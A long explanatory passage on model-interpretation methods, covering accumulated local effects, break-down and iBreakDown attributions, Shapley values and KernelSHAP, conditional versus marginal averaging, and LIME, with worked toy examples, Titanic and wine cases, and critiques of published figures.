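Plotting all three curves together can help show how correlated features affect them. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* does this for a random forest that predicts apartment prices per square metre. For floor area, the local-dependence profile is steeper than the other two because it includes the effect of correlated features such as the number of rooms. The partial-dependence and accumulated-local profiles are parallel, which suggests, according to the chapter, that the model is additive in these features.

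Parallel curves do not rule out interactions. If x1 and x2 were independent in the running example, the average local effect of x1 would be the mean of x2, which is 0, so both profiles for x1 would be flat, and therefore parallel, even though the features interact. The individual ceteris-paribus profiles are therefore still worth checking.

A gap between local dependence and the accumulated-local profile usually means that correlated features are contributing to local dependence. When partial dependence and the accumulated-local profile differ, the likely explanation is either an interaction with a correlated feature, as in the running example, or extrapolation, as with Apley's tree, whose training data came from an additive formula. We cannot determine which from the curves alone.

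*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook, recommends, as a rule of thumb, partial dependence when the features are uncorrelated or the two curves agree, and the accumulated-local profile when the curves differ. Molnar adds that in practice the two often look similar even when features are correlated.

### The limits of accumulated-local profiles

When features are strongly correlated, each interval of an accumulated-local profile uses different instances, so the profile does not show how one instance's prediction would change if we gradually changed the feature. In the running example, every ceteris-paribus profile for x1 is a straight line, but the accumulated-local profile is a parabola. An accumulated-local profile also has no set of individual curves to draw behind it, unlike a partial-dependence profile. If two features almost always change together,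 it may make little sense to separate their effects.

Adding up changes from left to right requires an order, which categories such as types of weather may not have. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* describes a way to create an order by placing categories next to each other if their instances have similar values of the other features. For example, seasons with similar temperatures and weather would be side by side. A different order can give a different curve, so a natural order is better where one exists.

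For numerical features, the analyst must choose the number of intervals. If there are too few, the curve may miss detail, and the limits of an interval can be far from the instances in it, which brings back extrapolation. The curve becomes shaky with too many intervals because each average uses only a few instances. Giving every interval the same number of instances helps, but if a feature has many low values and only a few very high ones, the last interval can cover a large part of the range with a single straight segment based on few instances. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that accumulated-local estimates are particularly sensitive to sample size.

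### Newer estimators

Several newer methods choose the intervals or the queries more carefully. DALE, for example, uses the model's exact derivative at each real instance, so it does not overwrite any values. Wide intervals are therefore safer, but DALE works only for models with a useful derivative, such as neural networks.

Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) extend DALE in *RHALE*, which chooses intervals of different widths automatically and shows how much the local effects vary around their average. One of their tests uses the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues in which two opposite slopes cancel. The average effect is again close to zero, but a plot of the local effects shows two separate groups at −5 and 5.

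The width of the intervals also affects this measure of variation. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance measured within an interval is the sum of the variance from real differences between instances with the same feature value and the variance from changes in the average effect across the interval. Only the first is of interest. RHALE searches for the intervals that minimize the measured variance, with a minimum number of instances in each and a slight preference for wide intervals. It therefore uses one wide interval where the effect is constant and several narrow ones where it changes quickly.

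For x1 in the running example, a single interval from −1 to 1 would give a variance of 1/3, all of it from the second part. The true variation at any value of x1 is zero, because all instances with that value have the same x2, so low variation in a RHALE plot doesn't prove that the features don't interact. Gkolemis and colleagues also acknowledge that the plot shows how much local effects vary overall, but not whether the same instances stay above or below the average from one interval to the next.

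Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, keep the intervals but change the queries. Their method, A2D2E, queries the model at every corner of a small cube around each instance and estimates the slope from all the predictions together, without needing derivatives. But with p features a cube has 2ᵖ corners, so a model with 13 features would need 8,192 queries per instance instead of two.

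One comparison used six additive functions and a model that predicts from the nearest training instances and so extrapolates badly. When the features were independent, partial dependence had the smallest error on all six functions. When they were highly correlated, A2D2E was best on five, and the standard accumulated-local estimator beat partial dependence on only four, sometimes by little. The standard estimator's advantage is therefore less reliable than Apley's examples suggest.

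Another test used a function that changes sharply away from the data. With a single interval, the standard estimator had an error of 80, compared with about 3 for both DALE and A2D2E. With ten intervals, the standard estimator's error fell to 4.6, and with 40, all three methods had errors of about 5. Chang and Chang conclude that the standard estimator remains a good choice and needs less computation when the model isn't sensitive to queries away from the data.

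Other recent work adds to the curve without changing its computation. *Improving interpretability in machine learning using confidence intervals in ALE plots* (2025) introduces the R package AleCI, which draws confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives a measure of feature importance from accumulated local effects.

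## How does the break-down method divide a prediction among features?

The curves in the last two sections show how predictions change with a feature. An attribution instead explains why one instance received its prediction, by dividing the gap between that prediction and the baseline, which is the average prediction over the reference data, into one share for each feature. Henry, the 47-year-old Titanic passenger, has a predicted chance of survival of 24.6%, and the baseline is 23.5%, so his features' shares must add up to about 1 percentage point. The individual shares are much larger. In *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a draft chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, travelling first class adds 18.5 points, while being male subtracts 12.4 and being 47 subtracts 12.5.

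### Shares in a linear model

Attribution is easiest in a linear model, where the prediction is a constant plus each feature's value times its coefficient. The product of value and coefficient might seem to be the natural share, but it depends on where the scale starts. Recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change the product, even if the model's predictions stayed the same. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, avoid this by measuring each value from its mean:

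share of feature j = coefficient of j × (the instance's value of j − the mean of j).

The model of mathematics grades from the first section has this form. Its prediction is 10.46 plus 0.77 times the student's Portuguese grade minus the average Portuguese grade, with the subtraction done first. For a student 3 points above average in Portuguese, the baseline is 10.46 and the share of the Portuguese grade is 2.31, so the prediction is 12.77. With more features, each share still depends only on its own feature.

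### Fixing features one at a time

A forest has no such coefficients. The break-down method instead gives the whole data set the instance's values, one feature at a time, and records how the average prediction changes:

1. Query the model on every row of the reference data and average the predictions. This is the baseline.
2. Pick a feature, overwrite its column with the instance's value, and average the new predictions.
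3. Record the change in the average as the feature's share.
4. Leave that column overwritten and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next feature.

At the end, every row is a copy of the instance, so the average equals the instance's prediction and the shares add up to the whole gap. If v(J) is the average prediction with the features in the set J fixed at the instance's values, the share of the next feature j is

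v(J and j) − v(J).

In an additive model, these shares don't depend on the order of the features, and in a linear model they equal the shares from the formula above. The usual plot is a waterfall chart, a series of bars from the baseline to the prediction.

Staniak and Biecek apply the method to a support vector machine, which is also hard to interpret directly. The model predicts the quality of red wines from 11 chemical properties. Its average prediction is 5.613, and its prediction for one wine is 5.032. That wine's alcohol content of 9.4% contributes −0.318 to the difference, and its volatile acidity contributes −0.193. Its citric acid partly offsets these, contributing +0.144.

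The running example uses a non-additive model, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2, where x1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and x2 equals x1. The baseline is 1/3 and the prediction at (1, 1) is 2, so the shares must add up to 5/3.

If we fix x1 first, every row has x1 = 1, the model returns 2x2, and the average prediction is 0. So x1 gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and x2 gets the remaining 2. If we fix x2 first, the model returns x1 + 1, which averages 1. Then x2 gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and x1 gets the remaining 1.

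The share of x1 is −1/3 at every value of x1, including its highest, 1, because x2 averages 0 and so the average prediction is 0 whatever we write in the x1 column. The baseline is above 0 only because the two features rise and fall together. Overwriting x1 removes that correlation, and the −1/3 is the resulting drop in the average prediction.

### A conditional definition with a marginal estimate

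Staniak and Biecek define v(J) as a conditional average. Since the joint distribution of the features is unknown, they estimate it by overwriting columns, which is marginal averaging. The two generally differ when features are correlated. At (1, 1) in the running example, the two kinds of averaging and the two orders give four different attributions:

| Averaging | Fixed first | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
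| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | x1 | −1/3 | 2 |
| Marginal | x2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Conditional | x1 | 5/3 | 0 |
| Conditional | x2 | 0 | 5/3 |

Conditional averaging assigns the entire contribution to the first feature, because any instance with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1, so learning the second value adds no information.

The source code of *Model Agnostic Approach to Breaking Down of Model Predictions* shows that the software overwrites columns, so its attributions are marginal. A later course chapter on the same methods, *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots*, calls the overwriting formula a "crude estimate".

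### Choosing an order

Seven features have 5,040 possible orders, and 13 have more than six billion. Staniak and Biecek describe two versions of a greedy search that picks a single order by making the best available choice at each step, without looking ahead.

The step-up search starts from the data set with no features fixed. At each step, it fixes the remaining feature that moves the average prediction furthest from the baseline. The step-down search starts from the instance, with every feature fixed. At each step, it releases one feature to vary as it does in the data, choosing the one for which the average prediction stays closest to the instance's prediction. The feature released last comes first in the explanation.

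Both searches put x2 first in the running example. Fixing x2 moves the average from 1/3 to 1, while fixing x1 moves it only to 0. Starting from the instance's prediction, releasing x1 lowers the average from 2 to 1, while releasing x2 lowers it to 0. Both searches therefore attribute 2/3 to x2 and 1 to x1. The step-up algorithm printed in the article measures distances from the instance's prediction instead of the baseline, which would put x1 first and give the other attribution. This looks like a misprint, since the code and the accompanying description both use the baseline.

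Staniak and Biecek report that the two searches give very similar attributions for the wine. The shares of alcohol, volatile acidity and sulphates are identical because both searches fix these three features first and in the same order. The other, smaller shares depend a good deal on the search, at least for this wine. Citric acid gets +0.144 from one search and +0.063 from the other, free sulphur dioxide gets +0.004 and +0.063, and the share of fixed acidity changes sign, from +0.024 to −0.007.

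A newer package, iBreakDown, ranks the features once, by how far each moves the average prediction when fixed alone, and then fixes them in that order. With 13 features, this requires computing about 26 averages, compared with 91 for a greedy search. Users can set the order themselves, according to the package manual by Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues (2023), *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions*.

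### The boy in second class

A sensible rule for choosing the order does not remove the underlying problem, which Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, illustrate with a two-year-old boy travelling in second class on the Titanic. Their random forest uses only age, sex and class, and gives him a 96.4% chance of survival. Here are his shares, in percentage points, for two orders:

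| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 |

The two orders give different explanations. In the first, second class lowers the prediction for a male passenger, since most people there were adults, but being two years old more than offsets this. In the second, the boy's age raises the prediction somewhat, and second class then raises it a great deal because most children travelled in third. Both explanations describe the same forest accurately. Whether second class raises or lowers the boy's prediction depends on whether we compare him with male passengers in general or with other small boys.

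The pattern also appears in the historical records, without any model. According to *Break-down Plots for Interactions*, 20.5% of male passengers survived. The rate was 13.5% for those in second class and 40.7% for boys aged 16 or under, but 91.7% (11 of 12) for boys in second class. If we consider class first, class gets −7 percentage points and age gets +78.2. If we consider age first, age gets +20.2 and class gets +51.

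Adding the separate effects of class and age to the overall rate gives 20.5 − 7 + 20.2 = 33.7%. The actual rate for these boys is 91.7%, and the 58-point difference is the interaction. (The chapter gives 57 because it misprints 91.7 as 90.7.) Reversing the order of the two features changes each share by the same amount (78.2 − 20.2 for age and 51 + 7 for class). Whenever two neighbouring features swap places, each share changes by the size of their interaction. In the forest, swapping age and class changes both of the boy's shares by 54.6 points, so that is the size of their interaction among males.

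### Giving two features a joint share

If an interaction makes the shares depend on the order, one remedy is to stop dividing it. Gosiewska and Biecek do this with iBreakDown, the method after which the package is named. It looks for pairs of features with a strong interaction and gives each such pair a single share:

1. For each feature, calculate a single score: the change from the baseline when only that feature is fixed.
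2. For each pair, calculate a joint score: the change from the baseline when both features are fixed.
3. Subtract the two single scores from the joint score. The result is the pair's interaction score.
4. Rank all the single scores and interaction scores together by absolute size.
5. Go down the ranking and fix each feature or pair, skipping any entry with a feature that is already fixed. The change in the average prediction at each step is the share.

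The scores determine only the order. The shares come from step 5 and still add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

At (1, 1) in the running example, the single scores are −1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2, and the joint score is 5/3. The interaction score is 5/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 4/3, the largest of the three scores in the ranking. The method therefore fixes x1 and x2 together and attributes the full 5/3 to the pair. This avoids having to choose between two conflicting attributions, but it doesn't show the separate roles of x1 and x2.

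A larger example in *Break-down Plots for Interactions* concerns Johnny, an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72, whose predicted chance of survival is 42.2%. The top of his ranking is as follows:

| Feature or pair | Score in the ranking (points) | Share (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | +27.0 | +27.0 |
| Fare and class | −23.1 | +3.9 |
| Class | +18.5 | skipped |
| Fare and age | −16.4 | skipped |
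| Fare | +14.3 | skipped |
| Sex | −12.5 | −8.3 |

The other three features contribute −3.9 points in total. Fare and class interact because 72 is a high fare for the ship but below the median for first class. Fare or class alone raises the average prediction considerably, but together they mean a cheap first-class ticket and raise it by only 9.8 points, or 3.9 once age is fixed.

A short bar for a pair can be misleading because it may combine larger changes in opposite directions. With age already fixed, class alone would add 8.6 points and fare would then subtract 4.6, but the bar shows only the net change of 3.9. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that combining separate effects and interaction in one number is a weakness, and suggest separating them in future work. The method also restricts each feature to one pair. Johnny's fare also interacts with his age, but the method skips that pair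 because it has already fixed both features.

The pairs vary between instances, even in the same forest. For Henry, who paid 25, the method pairs the fare with his port of embarkation and attributes +10.7 points to the pair.

For the two-year-old boy in second class, age and class together get +53.5 points. The shares must add up to 55.6, so about 2 points remain for sex, compared with −19 when sex came first. Pairing age with class removes the need to order those two features, but sex's share still depends on its position in the order.

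The method also needs more computation, because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of features. With 13 features there are 91 scores, and each one requires the model's predictions for the whole data set. *Break-down Plots for Interactions* warns that these scores become noisy in small data sets, and that the method selects interactions without testing their statistical significance. Users can also influence the result through a setting that multiplies the interaction scores before the ranking. The default is 1, but an example in the manual by Biecek and colleagues uses 500, which strongly favours pairs.

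It is also unclear whether the added detail helps people. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) found that explanations with interactions tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but that machine-learning practitioners in a user study made better use of the additive ones.

### Measuring how much the order matters

Another option is to keep one share per feature and show how much it depends on the order. Gosiewska and Biecek draw many random orders, calculate the break-down shares for each, and report the interquartile range of each feature's shares (the range of the middle half). Averaging a feature's shares over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, which the next section explains.

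For an additive model, the range is zero. The running example has only two orders, and each feature's share differs by 4/3 between them, which is again the interaction score. With more features, a wide range shows that a feature interacts with at least one other feature, but not which.

Gosiewska and Biecek use 100 random orders for a Titanic passenger. The package uses ten by default, which seems few when seven features have 5,040 possible orders. Gosiewska and Biecek call the range of results the uncertainty of the explanation, but it covers only the uncertainty from the order. The model, the data and the instance stay the same, so the range does not show how much the shares would change with a new sample of data or a retrained model.

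### How often do interactions appear?

To find out how often interactions like the Titanic boy's occur, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data. Each had two classes to predict, fewer than 100 features and no missing values.

Four models were trained on each of the 28 datasets: a random forest and three boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small trees, with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 splits the data once, on one feature, so a sum of such trees is additive. Depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 allows interactions among three. Explaining 50 instances per model gave 28 × 4 × 50 = 5,600 explanations.

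Gosiewska and Biecek state that about 71% of these explanations contain interactions, and conclude that additive explanations are not reliable enough. Their detailed tables do not support that figure. Adding up the entries for all 28 data sets gives about half as many:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
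| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |
| All four | 2,036 | 36% |

Excluding the depth-1 models raises the total only to 44%. Counting the models that had an interaction in at least one of their 50 explanations gives 82 of 112, or 73%, which is closer to 71%. But that doesn't match either, and it would be a much weaker claim.

The text and the tables are also inconsistent for the monks-problems-2 data set. According to the text, every explanation of a non-additive model for these data contains an interaction, but in the table, 32 of the 50 explanations of the depth-2 model have none.

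The trend across the models is more convincing, since the method finds more interactions in boosted models that can represent more of them. Even so, 36% is not an estimate of how often additive explanations mislead. iBreakDown reports a pair of features only if its interaction score is larger than both features' individual scores, because otherwise the method has already fixed at least one of them by the time it reaches the pair. The tables therefore omit weaker interactions, which also make the shares depend on the order of the features, so in this respect the benchmark may understate the problem.

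### Interactions in models that should have none

The 205 explanations in the first row are puzzling because the depth-1 models should be additive. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these interactions to correlations in the data, which would make sense if the method used conditional averages, as its definition implies. For example, suppose the additive model x1 + x2 has a baseline of 0 on data where x2 always equals x1. At (1, 1), conditioning on either feature also fixes the other, so each single score is 2. The joint score is also 2, so the interaction score is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

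But in *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*, both the printed algorithm and the package's code overwrite columns. Overwriting x1 in this model changes only the term x1. The single scores are then each 1 and the joint score is 2, so the interaction score is 0. The interaction score is 0 for any additive model, however strongly its features are correlated, so correlation alone cannot explain the 205 cases.

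The scale of the predictions is a likelier cause, though this is an inference. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the sum to a probability at the end. Staniak and Biecek explain classifiers through their probabilities. If the benchmark did the same, the depth-1 models were additive in log-odds but not in the probabilities that iBreakDown was explaining.

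This effect can be large. Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" for one instance in ten. The log-odds are −6, plus 4 for each "yes". The predicted probability is 0.2% with no "yes", 11.9% with one and 88.1% with two, and the baseline is 3.2%. For an instance with two, fixing either feature raises the average prediction to 19.5%, so each feature has a single score of 16.3 points. Fixing both raises the prediction 84.9 points above the baseline, and subtracting the two single scores leaves an interaction score of about 52 points. iBreakDown would report an interaction, even though depth-1 trees can represent this model exactly. The interaction exists on the probability scale and would disappear if we explained the log-odds instead.

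The scale may not fully explain the results. For 20 of the 28 data sets, no explanation of the depth-1 model contains an interaction, but for two others, all 50 explanations contain at least four interactions. For spambase, one of these two, no explanation of the depth-2 model contains an interaction, and only two explanations of the depth-3 model do. A change of scale would not obviously produce such an all-or-nothing pattern.

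Some of these interactions may be tiny, because the package code sets no minimum size. It can pair two features that have almost no effect, as long as their interaction score is slightly larger than their single scores. The tables count interactions but don't give their sizes, so we cannot tell how many of the 2,036 explanations would have been seriously misleading if the paired features had been given separate shares.

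## What do Shapley values and local surrogate models do differently?

If break-down shares depend on the order of the features, one solution is to average them over every order. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The running example, f(x1, x2) = (x1 + 1)x2 at (1, 1), has only two orders. With marginal averaging, the share of x1 is −1/3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The share of x2 is 2/3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 4/3. The two values add up to the full gap of 5/3.

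For the two-year-old boy on the Titanic, second class contributed −6.6 percentage points with the variables in one order and +48 in another. Gosiewska and Biecek report Shapley values of +24 for class, +41 for age and −9 for sex. Shapley values average over all orders, so nobody has to choose one, but the +24 doesn't show that the effect of class depends on the boy's age.

### From orders to sets

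A feature's share depends on which features come before it, but not on their sequence. We can therefore add up over sets instead of orders. As before, v(S) is the average prediction with the features in the set S fixed. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = the sum, over all sets S that do not contain j, of |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n things. The features in S can come before j in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (p − |S| − 1)! orders. Dividing the product of these two counts by p!, the number of ways to order all p features, gives the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S precede j. The formula therefore gives j's average break-down share over all orders.

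### The axioms

The usual argument for this average is that no other division meets four requirements, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the other features changes v equally.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two other functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares for those two.

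Break-down shares computed in a fixed order satisfy all of these except symmetry. Linearity is the hardest to justify. It is convenient for a forest, whose prediction is an average over trees. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that game theorists consider it less innocuous than the others.

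*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the article that introduced SHAP, uses a different list of requirements and argues that symmetry is redundant. Its main new requirement, consistency, is that a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample to the redundancy claim, using the product of three features that are each usually 0 and occasionally 1. When all three are 1, their Shapley values are equal. Adding the features in a fixed order gives almost all the credit to the last one, yet meets every requirement on the SHAP list.

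A bigger limitation is that the axioms don't tell us which v to use. For example, we could compare the prediction with that for a single reference instance instead of with the average prediction. At (1, 1) in the running example, the shares of x1 and x2 are 1/2 and 3/2 if the reference is (0, 0), but 0 and 2 if it is (−1, −1). Each pair of shares is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its v. Sundararajan and Najmi see a practical use for this freedom. If a rejected loan applicant is compared with a reference person of the same age, age gets no share, and the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change.

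### Reducing the cost

A model with p features has 2ᵖ feature sets. The heart-disease model has 13 features, so it has 8,192 sets, and evaluating each on all 270 patients would take about 2.2 million queries to explain one prediction. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets.

The simplest shortcut is to draw some random orders and average the break-down shares. KernelSHAP, which the SHAP article introduced, usually needs fewer queries for similar accuracy because it estimates all the shares together:

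1. Draw a sample of sets S.
2. Estimate v(S) for each by overwriting columns, as in the break-down method.
3. Describe each set by p inputs, with 1 for a feature in S and 0 for any other.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from these inputs, with the shares constrained to add up to the full gap. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The regression gives each set the weight (p − 1) / [C × |S| × (p − |S|)], where C is the number of sets of that size. With 13 features, a set of one or twelve features has 462 times the weight of a set of six or seven. If the sample includes every set, the result is exact.

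In the running example, fixing x1 alone changes the average prediction by −1/3, and fixing x2 alone changes it by 2/3. These changes add up to 1/3, which is 4/3 short of the 5/3 that the shares must total. The missing 4/3 is the interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally. The regression does the same because the two sets have equal weight. It adds 2/3 to each change and gets shares of 1/3 and 4/3, as before.

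### True to the model or true to the data?

Like Staniak and Biecek's article on the break-down method, the SHAP article defines v as a conditional average but estimates it by marginal averaging. In the running example, conditional averaging gives all 5/3 to whichever feature comes first, so the Shapley values are 5/6 each instead of the 1/3 and 4/3 from marginal averaging.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the estimate was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish a person's actual age from the age entered into a program. Changing the entered age leaves the other entries unchanged, even if age affects those attributes in the real world. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore given by the marginal average, which is the average prediction when the other inputs keep their usual distribution. Calculating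 it requires no causal knowledge about the outside world.

Conditional averaging, by contrast, can give a share to a feature that the model ignores. In the earlier example, where h(x1, x2) = x2, the ignored feature x1 gets 1/2 at (1, 1), compared with 0 under marginal averaging. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had no influence on the predictions, but all got non-zero conditional shares. Such shares could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature.

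The best argument for conditional averaging is still that marginal averaging relies on unrealistic cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this can give highly correlated features implausibly large shares. It can also be exploited to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and other researchers built models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on the unrealistic cases that KernelSHAP queries, so the explanations made the models look fair.

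Even a share for an unused feature can be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a conditional share because it is correlated with the inputs. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, such a share could reveal that the model relies on substitutes for it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the dummy axiom so that it requires a zero share only for features that affect neither the model nor the distribution of the data.

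Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because of how researchers measure success. Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of share with the exact contributions in linear models and found that the marginal shares were much closer. But they calculated the exact contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is by definition the marginal Shapley value.

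Chen and colleagues' loan experiment has a similar bias. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares and moved them to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, but in their model, moving a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal share.

In their biological experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares. But marginal shares worked about as well with a different linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

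Conditional shares are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no two instances in a data set have the same value for any feature, every feature appears to determine the prediction completely, so all features get equal shares. Averaging over similar instances helps, but the shares then depend on how similar the instances have to be.

Duplicating a feature changes conditional shares too. If we add a copy of x2 to the running example as a third feature, each feature gets 5/9, so the share of x1 falls from 5/6 although no prediction has changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason. They discuss one reply, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2, x1 gets the full 5/3. This removes the problem with copies, but the shares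 now depend on causal assumptions.

The marginal version is better for auditing what a program does with its inputs, provided nobody had a reason to manipulate the model's behaviour on unrealistic cases. The conditional version is more useful for finding proxies for a sensitive feature. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction between explaining a model and explaining the system it describes.

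### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. LIME fits a surrogate near a single instance and uses its coefficients as the explanation:

1. Create artificial points around the instance and query the model on them.
2. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance from the instance.
3. Fit a simple model g, usually linear with few features, to the weighted predictions.

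LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the error of g in imitating the model f, π contains the weights, and Ω penalises complexity. For tabular data, LIME usually divides numerical features into ranges and records only whether a point is in the same range as the instance. KernelSHAP is a version of this regression with different weights and no penalty. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, and its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

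The choice of weights can change the answer considerably. Suppose we explain f at (1, 1) by drawing x1 and x2 independently between −1 and 1, weighting each point by a bell curve centred on (1, 1), and fitting a linear model to the original values. The slopes depend on the width of the bell curve, measured by its standard deviation:

| Width | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
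| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Very large | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A narrow neighbourhood gives the slopes of the two ceteris-paribus profiles at (1, 1), and a very wide one gives the slopes of the partial-dependence profiles.

The slopes also depend on how we draw the points. Staniak and Biecek offer a variant called live, which copies the instance many times and replaces one randomly chosen feature in each copy. Each copy differs from (1, 1) in at most one feature, so the slopes are 1 and 2 at any width. If we draw only realistic points, with x2 = x1, the regression cannot separate the features. Very close to (1, 1), any two slopes that add up to 3 fit equally well, and the penalty determines which pair we get. Random sampling adds variation, and Staniak and Biecek call the choice of sample size an open problem.

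For the two-year-old boy, Gosiewska and Biecek report LIME effects of −0.16 for age, +0.41 for sex and −0.03 for class, all opposite in sign to his Shapley values. They suggest that interactions may be responsible, and *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* notes that a non-additive model has no unique additive explanation. A simpler reason may be that the LIME numbers are slopes, in which case the two methods could agree about the direction of every effect. A negative slope for age would mean that older passengers have lower predictions, which would give a two-year-old a positive share. The data code men as 0 and women as 1, so a positive slope for sex would give a boy a negative share. A negative slope for class would give him a small positive share for being in second class, since the average class number on the Titanic was above 2.

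### Products and interactions

Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values reveal little about some non-additive models. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, the average prediction stays at zero until every feature is fixed, so all the features get equal shares of the prediction. If there are two features, equal to 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each share is 1/2, although one value is a hundred times the other.

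A Shapley interaction index makes this easier to interpret by giving pairs of features a score of their own. For features i and j, it averages the quantity

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over the sets S of other features, with weights |S|! × (p − |S| − 2)! / (p − 1)!. When S is empty, this is the interaction score from iBreakDown, but the index also covers cases in which other features are already fixed.

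In the product of 10 and 0.1, the interaction is 1 and neither feature has a separate effect, so the equal shares are two halves of the interaction. In the running example at (1, 1), subtracting half of the 4/3 interaction from each Shapley value leaves −1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2. From these three numbers, a reader can tell that x1 raises the prediction only in combination with x2.

The Python package shapiq, released in 2024, estimates such interactions for pairs and larger groups of features. The number of results grows quickly, since 13 features already have 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Like Shapley values, the interactions depend on whether v is a marginal or a conditional average.

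### Can a share predict the effect of a change?

A feature can have a positive share even when raising it would lower the prediction. People often misread a positive share as a sign that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues show the error with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the baseline is 0, so x gets a share of +2. But 2 is the model's maximum, so any change to x would lower the prediction.

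Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result under three conditions:

- The shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and in an additive model each share depends only on that feature's own term. Marginal Shapley values meet this condition, but conditional ones do not if features are correlated.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as they do for neural networks of moderate size.
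- Some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of the instance that the user is asking about.

Suppose someone uses a rule to decide, from a feature's share, whether a model's prediction rises or falls with that feature near the instance. The rule has one worst-case success rate across models whose prediction rises and another across models whose prediction falls. These two rates add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin flip also reaches.

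The proof relies on the baseline. With a single feature, the share is the prediction minus the average prediction. If we raise the model's predictions far from the instance, the average goes up and the share goes down, but the predictions near the instance stay the same. A model with any given behaviour near the instance can therefore have any share.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the share and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

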